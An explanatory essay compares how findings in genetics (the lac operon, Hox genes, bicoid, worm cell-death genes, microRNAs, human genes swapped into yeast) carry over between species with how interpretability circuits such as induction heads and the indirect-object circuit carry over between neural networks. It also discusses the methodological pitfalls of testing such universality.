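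1. When there is no lactose, a protein called the repressor sits on the DNA beside the genes. It blocks RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA as the first step in making proteins.
2. When lactose enters the cell, an enzyme turns some of it into a related sugar, allolactose. This attaches to the repressor and weakens its grip on the DNA.
3. RNA polymerase can now copy the genes. One of the resulting proteins brings in more lactose and another breaks it down.

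The genes stay off if the cell also has glucose, which is easier to use.

Jacob and Monod published this model in 1961. At the Pasteur Institute, Monod had studied the lactose enzyme and Jacob had studied viruses that lie dormant inside bacteria. Jacob recalled that the two systems had seemed "mechanistically miles apart", according to *The Operon as a Conundrum of Gene Dynamics and Biochemical Constraints*. Both turned out to use a repressor, which was good evidence that repressors mattered widely in *E. coli*. It was much weaker evidence about other species, such as elephants, because both systems were in *E. coli*.

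Like bacteria, animals control genes with proteins that bind to particular stretches of DNA, and some of these proteins are repressors. But Struhl (1999), in *Fundamentally Different Logic of Gene Regulation in Eukaryotes and Prokaryotes*, argues that the default state of genes differs between bacteria and animals. In bacteria the default is "on", because RNA polymerase can copy any gene with a strong enough starting site unless something stops it. Animals, plants and fungi wrap their DNA around proteins, forming chromatin, which keeps the copying machinery away from the starting sites. Their genes are therefore "off" by default, and practically every one needs proteins called activators, usually several acting together, to switch it on.

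Struhl's main example is the yeast gene *HO*. An activator binds near the gene and brings in a group of proteins that loosen the chromatin. These proteins help bring in a second group, and only then can another activator bind and start the copying. The first activator may be long gone by then, so the loosened chromatin serves as a record that it was there. Struhl knew of no obvious counterpart in bacteria.

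Two organisms can even respond to the same sugar in these different ways. *N-acetylglucosamine Signaling* compares how *E. coli* and the yeast *Candida albicans* switch on the genes for digesting N-acetylglucosamine. In *E. coli*, a modified form of the sugar pulls a repressor off the DNA. In the yeast, the sugar binds to a protein that loosens the chromatin around the genes. A biologist who generalized from *E. coli* would correctly predict that the yeast switches on these genes when the sugar is present, but would wrongly expect the sugar to work by removing a repressor.

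### Hox genes and bicoid

Fruit-fly geneticists found genes that determine what each part of the body becomes. A fly with certain mutations in the gene *Ultrabithorax* grows a second pair of wings instead of a pair of small balancing organs. If the gene *Antennapedia* is active in the head, legs grow in place of antennae. These are two of the fly's eight Hox genes, which lie along the chromosome in roughly the same order as the parts of the body they affect, from head to tail.

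In 1984 Walter Gehring's laboratory in Basel and Matthew Scott and Amy Weiner in Indiana found that several of these genes contain nearly the same stretch of about 180 DNA letters, which codes for the part of the protein that binds DNA. Biologists used the stretch to search other species and soon found similar genes in frogs, mice and humans. Mammals have 39 Hox genes in four clusters, again arranged in head-to-tail order. The mouse genes are similar enough to work in a fly. In 1990 Jarema Malicki, William McGinnis and colleagues made flies produce a mouse Hox protein throughout their bodies, and the protein turned antennae into legs, much as the fly's own *Antennapedia* does.

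Hox genes occur in nearly all animals with left and right sides. Jellyfish and corals have some related genes, while sponges seem to have none. The genes' roles vary more, because the animals have different body parts. In flies they determine where wings grow, and in mice, which bones of the spine carry ribs.

In the fruit fly, the gene *bicoid* determines which end of the embryo becomes the head. The mother leaves RNA copies of the gene at the front of the egg, and the embryo makes Bicoid protein from them. The protein becomes more dilute as it spreads backwards, so the concentration at each nucleus depends on its position. High concentrations switch on genes for the head. If the mother's *bicoid* is defective, the embryo develops no head or thorax, and the front grows structures that belong at the tail.

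The *bicoid* gene is a standard textbook example of how an embryo gets its shape, but most insects don't have it. It arose more than 140 million years ago as an altered copy of a Hox gene, in a group of flies that includes fruit flies and houseflies. de Oliveira, Sobrinho-Junior and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary coincidence of adaptive changes in exuperantia and the emergence of bicoid*, put this group at over 72,000 species, about 7% of the roughly one million named insect species. Some flies in the group have since lost the gene.

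Other flies use different genes for the same purpose. For *Embryo polarity in moth flies and mosquitoes relies on distinct old genes* (2019), Yoon, Klomp and colleagues cut hour-old moth-fly embryos in half and compared the RNA at the two ends. The RNA most concentrated at the front came from *odd-paired*, a gene that fruit flies use later, when the body divides into segments. Embryos in which they blocked this RNA grew two tails. Injecting it at the back of other embryos produced a head at each end. They used the same method to find *pangolin* in one group of mosquitoes and a gene they named *cucoid* in another.

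The researchers also injected moth-fly embryos with RNA from the fruit fly's *odd-paired* gene. This RNA too produced two-headed embryos, although fruit flies never use the gene to place the head. The moth fly's gene evidently took on its new role through changes in when and where its RNA appeared, without any essential change to its protein.

Bicoid works partly by loosening chromatin around a small number of genes at the front of the embryo. *Asymmetric chromatin accessibility underlies anterior-posterior axis specification in moth fly embryos* (Amiri, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the moth fly's Odd-paired protein also loosens chromatin, but around the genes *homeobrain* and *sloppy-paired*, neither of which is known as a key target of Bicoid. Amiri and colleagues suggest that these genes may help start head development in many more insects than *bicoid* does. Nobody yet knows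 why flies have so often replaced the gene at the top of this pathway.

### Cell death and cell lineage in the worm

A developing *C. elegans* produces 1,090 body cells, and 131 of them die on schedule, leaving 959 in the adult. Robert Horvitz's group found that those 131 cells survive in worms that lack either of two genes, *ced-3* and *ced-4*. In worms that lack a third gene, *ced-9*, cells that would normally survive die. CED-9 normally keeps CED-4 inactive. In a cell that is due to die, another protein makes CED-9 release CED-4, which then activates CED-3, an enzyme that cuts up other proteins.

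Humans have counterparts of all three. The counterpart of CED-9 is BCL-2, which cancer researchers already knew because some lymphomas make too much of it. In 1992 David Vaux, Irving Weissman and Stuart Kim put the human *BCL-2* gene into worms, and some cells that should have died survived. The human protein could perform part of the worm protein's function, even though the two lineages separated more than 500 million years ago.

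The interactions between the proteins have changed more. In the worm, CED-9 inhibits CED-4 by binding to it directly. Human BCL-2 instead prevents mitochondria from leaking cytochrome c, which activates the human counterpart of CED-4. A diagram of the human pathway copied from the worm would show the right kinds of protein in the right general order but leave out the mitochondria.

Many other animals lack the worm's nearly fixed sequence of cell divisions. An early human embryo can split and form identical twins, which would be impossible if each cell already had a fixed fate. In 1961 Andrzej Tarkowski fused pairs of early mouse embryos, and some developed into single mice. Even some roundworms lack a fixed lineage. In the marine species *Enoplus brevis*, what the early cells become varies between embryos, except for the cell that founds the gut. Sea squirts are more closely related to humans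 than to worms, but their early lineage is largely fixed. A biologist therefore couldn't reliably predict whether an animal has a fixed lineage from how closely it is related to *C. elegans*.

### How lin-4 stopped looking like a worm peculiarity

Biologists have sometimes underestimated how widely a finding applies. In the late 1980s, Victor Ambros and Gary Ruvkun worked in Horvitz's laboratory on two mutant strains of *C. elegans* that developed on the wrong schedule. One had a defect in the gene *lin-4* and the other in *lin-14*. Ambros had shown that *lin-4* normally inhibits *lin-14*, but nobody knew how.

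A cell makes a protein in two steps. It copies the gene into messenger RNA, then uses that messenger to assemble the protein. At the time, the controls biologists knew of were mainly proteins that acted on the first step. Ambros found that *lin-4* produces only a very short piece of RNA, not a protein. Ruvkun found that when *lin-4* was active, *lin-14*'s messenger was still present but the cell made no protein from it. When the two compared their sequences, they saw that the short RNA, the first microRNA to be discovered, could pair with part of the messenger and so block the second step.

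They published their results in 1993 and were met with what the Nobel Assembly (2024) calls "almost deafening silence". Other biologists considered the mechanism a peculiarity of the worm, which was a reasonable guess because nobody had found anything like it in other species.

The guess lasted until 2000, when Ruvkun's group described a second microRNA gene in the worm, *let-7*, which helps the animal pass from its last larval stage to adulthood. Pasquinelli, Reinhart and Slack, working with Ruvkun and others, then looked for *let-7* RNA in other species. They found it in animals including vertebrates, sea squirts, molluscs, segmented worms and insects, but not in sponges, several relatives of jellyfish, yeast, *E. coli* or thale cress. In flies, as in worms, it appeared late in the larval stages. Worms, flies, frogs, chickens, mice and humans all have a version with the same 22-letter sequence,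 according to *Biogenesis and regulation of the let-7 miRNAs and their functional implications*.

Biologists soon identified hundreds more microRNAs, and humans have over a thousand microRNA genes. At least one comb jelly appears to have none, so the Nobel Assembly slightly overstates the case when it describes control by microRNA as universal among multicellular organisms. Many biologists think that plants and animals evolved their microRNAs separately.

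Pasquinelli and colleagues had looked for *lin-4* RNA in the same species and found none, which seemed to confirm that this gene, at least, was peculiar to worms. But flies and vertebrates have a similar microRNA, *miR-125*, which biologists now treat as their version of *lin-4*. Its sequence had changed enough for the first search to miss it. A gene that seems to be missing in other species may therefore have been overlooked because the search was too strict about what counted as the same gene.

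The genes that *let-7* and *lin-4* control vary more across species than the RNAs themselves. Both RNAs repress a gene called *lin-28* in worms and vertebrates, but apparently not in flies, according to *A let-7-to-miR-125 MicroRNA Switch Regulates Neuronal Integrity and Lifespan in Drosophila*. The protein that *lin-28* encodes limits how much *let-7* the cell makes. *A novel mechanism of LIN-28 regulation of let-7 microRNA expression* reports that in worms the protein attaches to a different part of the *let-7* RNA than it commonly does in vertebrates.

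### Replacing yeast genes with human ones

These are all single cases, so they can't show how often findings carry over. A 2015 study gives a better idea. Aashiq Kachroo, Edward Marcotte and colleagues removed essential genes from baker's yeast, one at a time, and replaced each with its human counterpart. Yeast and humans last shared an ancestor about a billion years ago.

The study tested a common assumption, which *From beer to breadboards* calls the ortholog–function hypothesis. Two genes in different species are orthologs if they descend from a single gene in the species' last common ancestor. The hypothesis is that orthologs have the same or similar functions. Biologists rely on it whenever they use what a gene does in yeast to predict what its human ortholog does.

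Kachroo and colleagues began with 547 essential yeast genes that each had exactly one human ortholog. They had usable copies of the human gene for 469 of them. They put each human gene into yeast on a small ring of DNA, switched off or removed the yeast gene, and checked whether the cells still grew. Of the 414 genes that gave clear results, the human version worked for 176 (43%). When they added other laboratories' published cases, the share rose to 47%.

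The best predictor of whether a human gene could replace its yeast counterpart was which other proteins the gene's product worked with. If one gene in a group whose proteins worked together could be replaced, the others usually could be too. Similarity between the human and yeast genes helped predict the result when more than half or fewer than a fifth of the amino acids matched. Most pairs fell between 20% and 50%, where similarity was a poor guide.

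| Group of yeast genes | Tested | Replaced by human genes |
|---|---|---|
| Making sterols (fatty molecules such as cholesterol) | 19 | 17 |
| The proteasome, which breaks down unwanted proteins | 28 | 21 |
| Three complexes that start DNA copying or help proteins fold | 13 | 0 |

Human genes that were short and very active also tended to work. Kachroo and colleagues combined several such features in a statistical model. For a randomly chosen pair of one replaceable gene and one irreplaceable gene, the model would give the replaceable one a higher score about 82% of the time.

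The proteasome's seven failures fell into two clusters of proteins that touch each other, including five from a single ring. Proteins in a ring have to fit together, so they may well evolve together, which would leave a lone human protein unable to fit its new partners. For one protein in the ring, the misfit was so small that changing a single amino acid made the human version work.

A 43% success rate is striking after a billion years of separate evolution, but it doesn't measure the chance that a given finding in yeast holds in humans. Essential genes probably change less than others, and the sample excluded yeast genes with no human ortholog or with several. The test was lenient in that a human gene passed if it kept yeast growing in the laboratory, even if it did other things in a human cell. It was also harsh, because a gene could fail simply because the human genes it works with were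 absent, and might have worked if the whole group had been moved together.

### Do parts change less than their arrangement?

The cases above suggest a pattern: evolution keeps the parts and changes how they are connected and used.

| Finding | What other species have in common with it | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| The lac operon | Proteins that bind DNA to control genes | Whether genes are on or off by default |
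| Cell death in worms | Counterparts of the three main proteins | How the signal passes between them |
| *let-7* | The RNA's sequence and late appearance | Some of the genes it controls |
| Hox genes | The genes and their head-to-tail order | The structures they shape |
| *bicoid* in fruit flies | Much of the network that it sets going | The gene that starts it |
| The genetic code | Nearly the whole code | A few codons in some groups |

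The first three rows fit the pattern well. The moth fly's *odd-paired* also fits, because this old gene took on a new use with no essential change to its protein.

The last three rows fit less well. For Hox genes, both the parts and their arrangement have survived. The order in which these genes are active along the body is one of the oldest known features of animal development, and it can persist even after the genes lose their order on the chromosome. In *Oikopleura*, a small swimming relative of sea squirts, the Hox genes have scattered across the genome but are still active in roughly head-to-tail order.

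With *bicoid*, by contrast, the network has lasted while the gene that starts it has changed. According to *Ancient mechanisms for the evolution of the bicoid homeodomain's function*, beetles, wasps and midges lay out the body with a network similar to the fruit fly's, but different genes start it at the front. The yeast study includes a smaller case of the same kind. A human enzyme in the sterol pathway could replace an unrelated yeast enzyme because both carry out the same chemical reaction, so the step in the pathway was conserved even though the enzyme was not.

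The genetic code is the most serious exception to the pattern. It assigns amino acids to codons, which makes it a clear example of an arrangement, yet it has changed less than almost any protein.

Levy and Currie's suggestion that evolution tends to preserve the most basic features explains these cases better, but it needs refining. *bicoid* is about as basic to a fruit fly as a gene can be, since an embryo without its protein has no head. Evidently, evolution can replace even an essential part. How much else would have to change at the same time seems to matter more. Changing a codon's meaning affects every protein that uses it. A new gene at the top of the fly's network may only need to appear at the front of the egg and switch on a few of the right genes, and it could work alongside the old gene for a time. This explanation is plausible but not established, and the ciliates' altered codes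 show that even a change with many consequences can occur.

Even where the pattern seems to hold, there is reason to distrust it, because biologists have checked far more species for parts than for connections. They can search a DNA database for a gene in minutes, but to find out what the gene controls in a new species, they have to do experiments on the animal. The yeast study counted only parts. "Parts change less than their arrangement" is a sensible first guess about a new finding, but nobody has measured how often it is right.

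### How hindsight chose the famous cases

Hox genes, cell-death genes and microRNAs are famous largely because they turned out to be widespread across species. Each contributed to a Nobel Prize, in 1995, 2002 and 2024 respectively. If the microRNA *let-7* had existed only in roundworms, *lin-4* would probably be known to only a few hundred specialists. A list of famous discoveries in worms and flies is therefore a poor guide to how often such discoveries hold in other species, because many of them became famous for doing so.

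The famous failures are also a selected group. The lac operon and *bicoid* became well known before anyone had checked them in many species, and people write about their limits because they are surprising. People rarely write about a yeast gene that turned out to have no human counterpart, although this is the most common outcome. *Humanized yeast to model human biology, disease and evolution* estimates that yeast shares about 30% of its genome with humans. Biologists haven't recognized a human counterpart for most of the rest.

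Later work also changed which findings seemed to have a wide scope. In 1995, Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard shared the Nobel Prize for work on the genes that shape the fly embryo, including *bicoid*, and biologists hadn't yet discovered how few insects have that gene. That year, a biologist could reasonably have cited *bicoid* as a finding with a wide scope and *lin-4* as one with a narrow scope.

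## Testing a circuit in other networks

Researchers who have found a circuit in one network can often look for it in another within days, whereas biologists took decades to learn how few insects have *bicoid*. Researchers have tried this with retrained copies, larger models, models from other developers and networks that aren't transformers. The simplest circuits have turned up in almost every network tested. The more elaborate ones have matched less well, and it is often hard to tell whether the networks differ or the test failed.

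### Curves, induction heads and size

Olah and colleagues' 2020 evidence for universality came mainly from four image networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. All four had curve detectors and neurons that respond to a boundary between coarse and fine texture. The networks differ in design, but they were trained on the same collection of photographs, and both kinds of neuron are simple and sit in early layers. Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal because they had not compared features systematically.

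Olsson and colleagues surveyed induction heads more fully in 2022, studying 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. Those with two or more layers formed induction heads early in training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that these heads formed after roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens in models of every size. It also reports that name movers and other specialized heads appeared at similar points in Pythia models of different sizes. The algorithm behind the indirect-object task often stayed the same during training even when individual heads changed. However, all the Pythia models learned from the same text, so this is evidence of similarity across sizes but not across model families.

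### Two ways of adding on a circle

In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported an apparent counterexample to universality. They trained small transformers on modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number, as hours do at 12. Networks with different kinds of attention seemed to learn different algorithms, which the researchers named Clock and Pizza.

Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. To add 9 and 5 on a clock face, a Clock network adds their angles, 270° and 150°, to get 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock. A Pizza network treats each number as an arrow from the centre and adds the arrows. Their sum points to 7, halfway between 9 and 5, and twice 7 is 14, or 2 o'clock.

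Suppose the numbers wrap round at *n*, and write θ_a = 2πfa/n for the angle of the number *a*, where *f* is how many times the numbers wind around the circle. The Clock computes the point

(cos(θ_a + θ_b), sin(θ_a + θ_b))

and the Pizza computes

(cos θ_a + cos θ_b, sin θ_a + sin θ_b) = 2 cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2) × (cos((θ_a + θ_b)/2), sin((θ_a + θ_b)/2)).

The factor 2 cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2) sets the length of the Pizza's arrow, which shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle and vanishes for 9 and 3. A Pizza network should therefore respond more weakly to nearly opposite pairs, while a Clock network should respond equally strongly to all pairs. Both kinds of network use several values of *f* at once, so they can still produce an answer when two numbers cancel at one of those values.

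Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded one network of each kind from Zhong's team and examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention. In both networks, the inputs for a given *f* formed the flat disc produced by adding arrows, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. The supposed Clock also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong's team had considered characteristic of a Pizza. After studying hundreds more circuits, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that both designs learn the same algorithm and that the Clock doesn't arise naturally.

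They did find a different shape in one design, which has no attention and receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together. Its inputs formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut), which takes four dimensions to describe here. They count the disc and the torus as one class because the disc is a projection of the torus.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the shared scheme as an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. In the exact version, a number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and of 3 when divided by 5, must be 8. The networks add modulo 59, which is prime, so they use near-divisors instead. Neurons with *f* = 15 repeat every 59/15 ≈ 3.9 steps, so if they respond strongly to one number, they also respond to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. Groups of neurons with other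 spacings rule out the wrong answers.

The two papers are not independent, because Gavin McCracken was a lead author of both. The case against two separate algorithms is still good, because it includes evidence from the networks that led researchers to propose them. Whether a disc and a torus are "the same" is closer to a matter of definition.

### The same design, trained again

Retraining a network from another seed is the smallest change researchers can make, so it gives a baseline for larger changes. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did this for 26 designs with 2 to 12 layers. They trained each of the smaller designs 50 times and each design the size of GPT-2 small five times. They recorded where each attention head in one network attended on a set of prompts, then looked for the most similar head in the same layer of every other copy.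 They scored the similarity of the heads' attention patterns, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

In one eight-layer design, the average score fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again. The dip was larger in deeper designs and usually occurred between 40% and 80% of the way through the network. The induction and S-inhibition heads of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small are in that region, so they may be among the harder parts of the circuit to find again in a retrained copy.

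The optimizer, the rule that adjusts the weights during training, also affected how similar the copies were. When Bali and colleagues switched to one that keeps shrinking the weights towards zero, heads in the deeper networks became considerably more alike between copies, while the networks predicted text about equally well. Two laboratories could therefore disagree about how universal a circuit is because of a setting that hardly affects performance.

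The residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer adds to, was more consistent than the heads. But Bali and colleagues used a different similarity score for it, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. Their scores for heads also measure only where heads attend, not what they copy.

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) tested function as well, using a model with 51 million parameters and 128 heads. Xu trained it six times on children's stories that sometimes included a code word and later asked for it. All six copies learned the task, and each relied on a different small set of heads.

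In one copy, the four important heads were in the first layer. Removing them cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four others from that layer made no difference. In a second copy, Xu identified four heads in the last two layers, and removing them cut accuracy from 53% to 27%. Removing the second copy's first-layer heads with the same numbers as the important ones in the first copy lowered accuracy about as much. Xu took this to mean that both copies use those heads. The control doesn't support this, because it removed random heads only from the last two layers. As Trott points out, a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so removing any four first-layer heads might have had the same effect.

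The copies also performed differently on harder questions, which had longer gaps and distracting words. The copy with heads in several layers reached 66% accuracy, compared with 33% for the one that used only the first layer. Two copies are too few to establish that the difference in circuits caused the difference in accuracy. If it did, a researcher who knew only that both networks could do a task couldn't predict how they would do on a harder version.

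Some of the structures that recur across networks may be smaller than an attention head. According to *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores*, separately trained transformers have different weights but share computations in only a few dimensions. In GPT-2 models of several sizes, a single direction controls whether a verb agrees with a singular or a plural subject, and reversing it swaps singular and plural throughout the text the model writes.

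### Induction in other families and in Mamba

Xu also looked for induction heads in three larger models. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers from different developers, trained on different text. OLMoE, from the same developer as OLMo, is a mixture of experts, so it uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for any one token. Three or four heads in each model had a strong induction pattern. Removing these heads nearly eliminated each model's ability to continue "A B … A" with B when the tokens were random.

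The result is less secure than it seems, because none of the models did well on this test even before any heads were removed. They ranked B first in only 4%, 1% and 5% of sequences. Removing random heads from the same layers of OLMoE also cut its score from 4.8% to 1.3%, and in one control, removing random heads raised Pythia's score from 4% to 36%. A test on ordinary text is more convincing, because removing OLMoE's induction heads lowered accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads did.

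Removing the previous-token heads also nearly eliminated induction in all three models, as expected if induction heads depend on them. This test removed two to three times as many heads as the induction-head test, but the controls reported for the two are identical, so the comparison may be unfair. Even so, the two-step arrangement from small transformers seems to hold in all three models.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) made a more demanding comparison, between Pythia-160M and a Mamba model of 130 million parameters trained on the same text. Mamba is a language model with no attention heads. It processes text in order and updates a summary, called its state, at every token. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of both models and ran a million tokens through them. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated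 with it most closely.

The average best match was 0.68. This number is hard to interpret on its own, because each feature had almost 600,000 candidate matches and sparse autoencoders learn somewhat different features each time they are trained. The team therefore repeated the comparison with smaller changes.

| Comparison with Pythia-160M | Average best match |
|---|---|
| The same model, with newly trained autoencoders | 0.806 |
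| The same design, trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random features | Below 0.2 |

Retraining the autoencoders alone accounts for 0.194 of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1. Changing the seed adds another 0.081 and replacing the transformer with Mamba adds 0.044, so by this measure the architecture made less difference than the seed. Matching features also sat at similar relative depths. A feature in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 usually had its counterpart around layer 12 of Mamba's 24. These results don't show how similar the two models would have been if they had learned from different text.

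Mamba also has an induction circuit. In a transformer, a previous-token head records at each token's position which token came before it. In Mamba, a different kind of component, which blends each token with the few before it, does much the same job. Wang and colleagues found that this component often writes information about one token into the state at the next.

### Indirect objects in three models

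The indirect-object circuit is a harder test because it depends on several kinds of head. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for four of them in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, using 500 sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". All three models preferred the right name to the wrong one at least 99.6% of the time.

Xu identified heads by their attention patterns. For example, name-mover candidates are heads that attend from the last word to the right name much more than to the wrong one. Xu then replaced the outputs of each group of heads with their averages and measured how often the right name was still the model's top prediction.

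| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90% | 88% | 59% |
| Previous-token | −82 points | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Pythia depends most on its previous-token heads, OLMo on its S-inhibition heads and OLMoE on its name movers. Pythia even does slightly better without its name movers. It could still do a task about dates perfectly well without its previous-token heads, so removing them didn't just damage the model generally.

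Pythia also seems to have a second way to reach the answer. When Xu removed the name movers and S-inhibition heads together, accuracy fell by 53 points and the model began to favor the wrong name. Removing the name movers alone had produced no sign that they mattered. This is similar to the backup heads in GPT-2 small, where removing the main name movers also changed little.

Measuring accuracy exaggerates the contrast between models. OLMoE's accuracy is only 59% because it often predicts a word that isn't a name. An ablation can therefore raise or lower its score without affecting the choice between "Mary" and "John", which is what the original study measured. OLMoE made the right name about 50 times as likely as the wrong one before Xu removed its S-inhibition heads, and less than three times as likely afterwards. So S-inhibition heads contribute in all three models, although they have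 the largest effect on accuracy only in OLMo.

Xu tested only one trained copy of each model. Retrained copies of the same design can use different heads, so some of the differences between Pythia and OLMo might also appear between two copies of Pythia trained from different random seeds. Xu acknowledges that nobody knows whether the most important kind of head would stay the same.

### Three more tasks

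Xu repeated the experiment with three other tasks. In one, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1632 to the year 16" with a later year. In another, it continues a sequence such as days of the week. In the third, it completes a statement of where someone lives, as in "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in". For each task, Xu tested previous-token heads, induction heads and a group chosen to suit the task, such as heads that attend to the starting year. The table shows the group Xu identified as most important.

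| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | Task-specific, −69 points | Task-specific, −1 | Previous-token, −6 |
| Next in sequence | Task-specific, −38 | Task-specific, −81 | Previous-token, −58 |
| Where someone lives | Task-specific, after filtering, −16 | Previous-token, −32 | Previous-token, −38 |

Including the indirect-object task, there are twelve combinations of task and model. Xu concludes that no two have the same main kind of head at a comparable strength. This standard makes it easy to call circuits different, because two models could use the same heads for the same purpose and still fail to match if one had better backup heads. The last row also fits the conclusion poorly, since previous-token heads matter most in both OLMo and OLMoE, with drops of 32 and 38 points.

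Some of the other figures are hard to interpret too. OLMo's 81-point drop came from removing five heads in the first layer, but removing five random heads from that layer caused an average drop of 58 points. On the later-year task, removing the task-specific heads hardly changed OLMo's accuracy but cut its margin in favour of later years by about 40%, an effect that measuring accuracy alone would have missed.

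On the last task, removing the five heads that attended most to the right city unexpectedly raised Pythia's accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five mainly attend to the first token of the text, whatever that token is, and Xu thinks this activity was interfering with the task. Filtering out such heads produced a group whose removal did lower Pythia's accuracy. The same filter failed in OLMo because the task depended on some heads of this kind.

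Xu's data support the more modest conclusion that an attention pattern may identify an important head in one model but not in another. Xu recommends retesting every candidate group in each model and also removing the heads one at a time.

Xu also noticed that previous-token heads mattered most to OLMoE in three of the four tasks, and suggests that mixture-of-experts models rely on them. The study included only one such model, so this is a hypothesis to test on others.

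### Does GPT-2 small fail its own task?

Xu reports that GPT-2 small can't do the indirect-object task. The model's top prediction was the right name for 13% of the sentences, and it ranked the right name above the wrong one only 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The original study reported 99.3% for the same comparison. The circuit is meant to explain how the model does the task, so the explanation depends on the model being able to do it.

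The wording of the sentences doesn't explain the gap. Xu's template is nearly the same as the original's, and both studies mixed the two orders of the names. Xu chose names that are single tokens for Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, so a few may have been split in two for GPT-2, but that would hardly bring its accuracy down to chance. The published template also has a space after the final "to". A stray space can hurt a language model's performance, but the other three models could still do the task with the same sentences.

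A more likely explanation is that Xu tested a different network. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, "GPT-2 124M" is a network with GPT-2 small's design that was trained from scratch on other text using nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's training code. The later paper uses the same label in its tables but doesn't specify whose weights it means. If the label refers to the same network in both papers, that network's failure is not evidence about the circuit in OpenAI's model.

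It would instead show how much can depend on the model instance, since two networks of the same design would perform very differently, one almost perfectly and the other at chance. Running Xu's 500 sentences through OpenAI's published weights would settle the question and could take only minutes on a laptop.

### Comparing numbers and reading code

Other studies have found similar mechanisms within a family of models and different ones outside it. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, examined how transformers with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters decide which of two numbers is larger. Models in Alibaba's Qwen family used a similar mechanism, in which a few attention heads write the relevant signal. In other families, the information appeared much earlier in the network and was spread over many components.

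Agreement within Qwen is weak evidence of convergence, because models in a family usually share a developer, a design and much of their training data. Some smaller Qwen models were also trained partly on the outputs of larger ones. The differences between families are more informative. All of these models can compare numbers despite these differences, so the task evidently doesn't require one particular circuit.

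In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) compared two models that write code, one from Qwen and one from DeepSeek. He examined 58 constructs in Python, such as `for` loops, and 57 in Rust. For each construct, he wrote 50 prompts that used it in different ways and kept the neurons active in all of them. He then removed the neurons that were also active when the keyword appeared without its usual meaning, for instance inside a comment. The share of neurons that remained measures how much of the circuit is specific to the construct.

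The constructs with the most specific circuits were broadly the same in both models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But for both languages, the share peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and at layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek. The number of layers doesn't explain the difference, since the Qwen model has 28 and the DeepSeek model has 32. Qwen also handled the information in later layers than the other models in the study on number comparison.

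The method may explain some of this gap. Wilam counted a neuron as active if its output was above 0.5 or below -0.5, in every layer of both models. If typical outputs are larger in one model, or grow at a different rate from layer to layer, the same cutoff will select different proportions of neurons. It selected nearly all the neurons in Qwen's late layers. In DeepSeek, the circuits for six of the Python constructs were almost empty until layers 10 to 12, so a peak at layer 6 or 7 could be based on very few neurons. Repeating the analysis with a cutoff adjusted for each layer would show how much of the gap remains.

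### How to read a mismatch

When a test doesn't find a known circuit in a new network, the network may use a different mechanism, or the same mechanism in different parts. The test may also have missed a circuit that is there. This last possibility is usually the easiest to check, and it is worth checking because the tests are noisy even within a single network.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows how noisy automated circuit searches can be. The researchers ran a search three times for each of five kinds of input. In Pythia models of 70 to 410 million parameters, 87–89% of the connections that seemed specific to one kind of input appeared in only one of the three runs. Of the connections common to all five kinds, 60–82% appeared in all three runs. Much of the apparent difference between circuits was therefore noise from the search. The common connections alone gave the right answer 72–107%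 as much probability as the full circuits did.

Two teams may also find different circuits, even in identical networks, if they word their prompts differently. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, and each variant's circuit worked on the other variant's prompts in only 43 of them.

Biologists made a similar mistake with *lin-4*, which seemed to be missing from flies and vertebrates because the first search was too strict. To guard against this, they use positive controls, running the same test on a sample known to contain what they are looking for. A circuit researcher could likewise first check that the method finds something already established in the new network, such as its induction heads. If the method misses those too, its failure to find name movers is weak evidence that the network lacks them.

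Without such a control, researchers can explain away almost any negative result. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes nine heads in Pythia-160M that were meant to show that the model, like GPT-2 small, shares machinery across tasks. The heads had a noticeable effect on only two tasks, and on those, random heads had an equal or larger effect. The researchers suggest that Pythia does this work in later layers and that their test is less sensitive there. Both are possible, but the result fits equally well with Pythia having no shared machinery of this kind.

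If the test works but the circuit doesn't appear where expected, researchers can look for the same steps in other parts of the network. One way is to test predictions that follow from the mechanism, whichever heads carry it out. If a network finds the indirect object by detecting repeated names, an extra sentence that repeats "Mary" should mislead it, as it did GPT-2 small. A network that was misled in this way but had no recognizable name movers might well be using the same mechanism with different components.

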